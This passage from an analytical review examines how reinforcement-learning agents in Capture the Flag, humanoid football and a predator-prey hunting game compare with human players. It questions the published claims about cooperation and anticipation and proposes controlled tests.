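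People and agents both camped in the opponents' base and followed teammates. The snapshot that played most like people was taken after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. In the ratings published in 2019, the agent overtook the average human player after about 100,000 games and strong human players after about 180,000. Its style was therefore most human around the time it was about as strong as good human players. By the end of training, it was much stronger than they were and played less like them.

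The agents may have gone on to discover tactics that people don't use. Jaderberg and colleagues say that agents followed their teammates less as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. Alternatively, equally strong teams may simply get into similar situations, which the clusters also reflect. Comparing people and agents only in matching situations, such as when the teammate has just picked up the flag, would help distinguish these explanations. The snapshot closest to human play may also not be very close to it, because the smallest distance only shows that the other snapshots are further away.

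### People and agents on the same team

In the tournament, people beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues say this suggests that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never played with, including humans.

The team version of Elo gives a simpler explanation. A 5% chance of winning corresponds to a deficit of about 510 points. If all the agents are equally strong, the agent on the mixed team cancels out one of its opponents, so the entire deficit is the difference between one person and one agent. Two people would then be about 1,020 points behind two agents and would win roughly 0.3% of their games. Adding up individual ratings therefore reproduces the results without assuming any special cooperation. The 5% figure is also uncertain, because forty people playing seven games each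 make 280 appearances, and these were spread over every combination of teammates and opponents.

To test for cooperation, one could compare how often the agent wins with a human teammate and with a scripted bot of the same rating. A higher win rate with the human would mean that the agent and the human benefit from playing together. One could also compare the human's results with the agent and with an equally strong human teammate, to see whether the agent hinders the human more.

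In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. New Scientist reported that pairs of one human and one agent did better than pairs of humans, and that people preferred artificial teammates. The players didn't know who was human, so the ratings are unlikely to reflect an attitude towards machines. They may instead reflect winning, since a teammate that keeps bringing back flags will seem helpful even if it pays no attention to its partner.

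Strong play doesn't guarantee that people will like an agent as a teammate. In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues had people play the card game Hanabi with a learned agent and with a rule-based one. The scores were not significantly different, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent. Its conventions were probably easier to understand. That matters more in Hanabi, where players depend on each other's hints, than in Capture the Flag, where one player can carry the flag home alone.

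### Why the humanoids had no human opponents

Liu and colleagues considered a human baseline unfeasible for humanoid football because people have no natural way to control the humanoid's body. A player has to set 56 joint targets every 30 milliseconds, but the two sticks of a gamepad supply only four numbers at a time.

A person could steer a humanoid with a gamepad while a trained network moved the joints. For example, the sticks could set the direction and speed of running, and a button could trigger a kick. Matches between people playing this way and the trained agents would compare decisions, such as when to pass, but not the skill of running and kicking, which the network would control for the human players. The network would also have to run and kick as well as the agents' own policies, or the people would lose because their humanoids moved worse.

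The simulation differs from human football in ways that affect playing style too. Liu and colleagues note that the humanoids have no neural delays and never tire. The agents also never have to look at the ball or the other players, and the researchers think this probably discourages running backwards or hanging back. A human defender runs backwards partly to keep the ball in view. If the agents never run backwards, the reason may be their inputs rather than their understanding of defence.

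### Anticipation in athletes

Liu and colleagues compare their agents with human athletes only by analogy. Athletes' performance is correlated with how well they interpret a situation and predict what comes next. Liu and colleagues found a similar correlation between an agent's Elo and how well a probe could forecast the game from the agent's hidden state, and they conclude that the agents learn to make predictions much as human footballers do.

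The analogy between agents and human players is based on three publications about people. Jordan Muraskin and Jason Sherwin (2015) recorded electrical activity from baseball batters' scalps and attributed the batters' expertise to a tighter coupling of perception and action. Eder Gonçalves and colleagues (2015) reviewed research on anticipation in football. André Roca, Mark Williams and Paul Ford (2012) studied which activities during a footballer's development are associated with superior anticipation and decision making. The baseball study is the furthest from team play, because a batter has to judge a pitch rather than a teammate's intentions.

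Sports scientists often test anticipation by showing players a film that stops just before a pass or a shot and asking what will happen next. A correct answer shows that the player can use the information to guide a response. For the agents, a probe made the prediction from their internal activations, so a correct prediction does not by itself show that the agents can use the information.

People also need anticipation more than the agents do. A ball moving at 10 metres per second travels 2.5 metres in the quarter of a second a person takes to react, so a player who waits to see where a pass is going will react too late. The ball moves only 0.3 metres in the 30 milliseconds between an agent's decisions. An agent could therefore play well by reacting quickly, and stronger agents might forecast better for some other reason, such as tracking the current state of play more accurately.

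In a matched test, people and agents would watch the same recorded play, stopped at the same moment, and then respond in the same way, for instance by moving to intercept a pass they could no longer see. Both groups would need to range from weak to strong, and the agents would need a human reaction delay and no more information than the screen shows. The agents' training would also have to include short blackouts, or they might respond badly just because they had never lost their inputs before. If stronger players in both groups moved to the right place more often, the analogy between agents and people would rest on the same ability measured in the same way. The delayed Capture the Flag agents would be good candidates, because they always had to act on observations a quarter of a second old.

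To compare internal states, researchers could also record people's brain activity during the same clips, fit the same kind of probe to those recordings and to the agents' hidden states, and compare how early each probe can predict where the pass will go. The comparison of the virtual rodent with real rats is a precedent for this approach.

### Hunting prey that people control

In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) examined the agents' internals and also included human participants, who played a different role from the agents examined. In their game, one to three predators have 30 seconds to catch one prey in a square arena. Each predator learned separately, with a small network that had no memory and received every player's position and velocity.

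Cooperation mattered most when the predators could accelerate only 80% as hard as the prey. A lone predator then rarely succeeded. If predators hunted independently, and H₁ is the success rate of one, the success rate of n would be

H_n = 1 − (1 − H₁)^n

With H₁ = 0.2, for example, two predators would succeed 36% of the time and three 49%. The trained groups did much better than this formula predicted, except for pairs in which only the predator that made the catch received the reward. When both members of a pair received the reward, one chased the prey while the other often took a different route to block its escape. The places the chaser visited correlated with those the prey visited (0.65), but the blocker's did not (0.01).

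Tsutsui and colleagues drew t-SNE maps of the networks' last hidden layers and coloured each point by the predators' distances from the prey. The colours separated clearly for predators that shared rewards but not for those that didn't. No input gave the distance between the other predator and the prey, so the network must have computed something related to it. The researchers also programmed predators to follow simple rules, such as chasing if closer to the prey and otherwise sometimes waiting in ambush. These predators behaved much like the trained ones, though some similarity was inevitable because the ambush points came from the trained predators' behaviour. As with the tank script in StarCraft II, the rules show that distances are enough to produce the behaviour, but they don't show that the network relies on distances.

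The study concludes more broadly that collaborative hunting doesn't require sophisticated cognition such as reasoning about what others think. The agents demonstrate this well for an open arena where every player is visible. Lions and chimpanzees also divide into chasers and blockers, but this similar behaviour doesn't show which abilities the animals use.

Ten men in their early twenties then controlled the prey with a joystick, each playing 50 episodes in each of five conditions. As before, hunts succeeded more often when there were more predators. But the predators' hidden states formed quite distinct groups on the t-SNE map depending on whether a person or an agent controlled the prey, and lone predators sometimes behaved oddly, such as by staying in one place. The predators could therefore succeed in situations that their networks represented differently from those they had trained on.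 The hidden states may have differed simply because people steered the prey to places where the artificial prey seldom went, which would have changed the networks' inputs.

A hunt counted as successful if the prey left the arena, so the success rate also partly measures how well people handled the joystick. The artificial prey escaped more often than the human-controlled prey, and some of that gap may come from people steering their prey out of the arena. Counting catches and exits separately would show how well the predators hunted.

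Because no human played a predator, the experiment cannot show whether people hunt as the agents do. Pairs of people could play the predators with a shared reward, and the same heat maps would show whether they also split into a chaser and a blocker. The researchers could also shift one predator mid-chase and compare how a human partner and an artificial one change direction, to test whether people and agents respond to the same distances.
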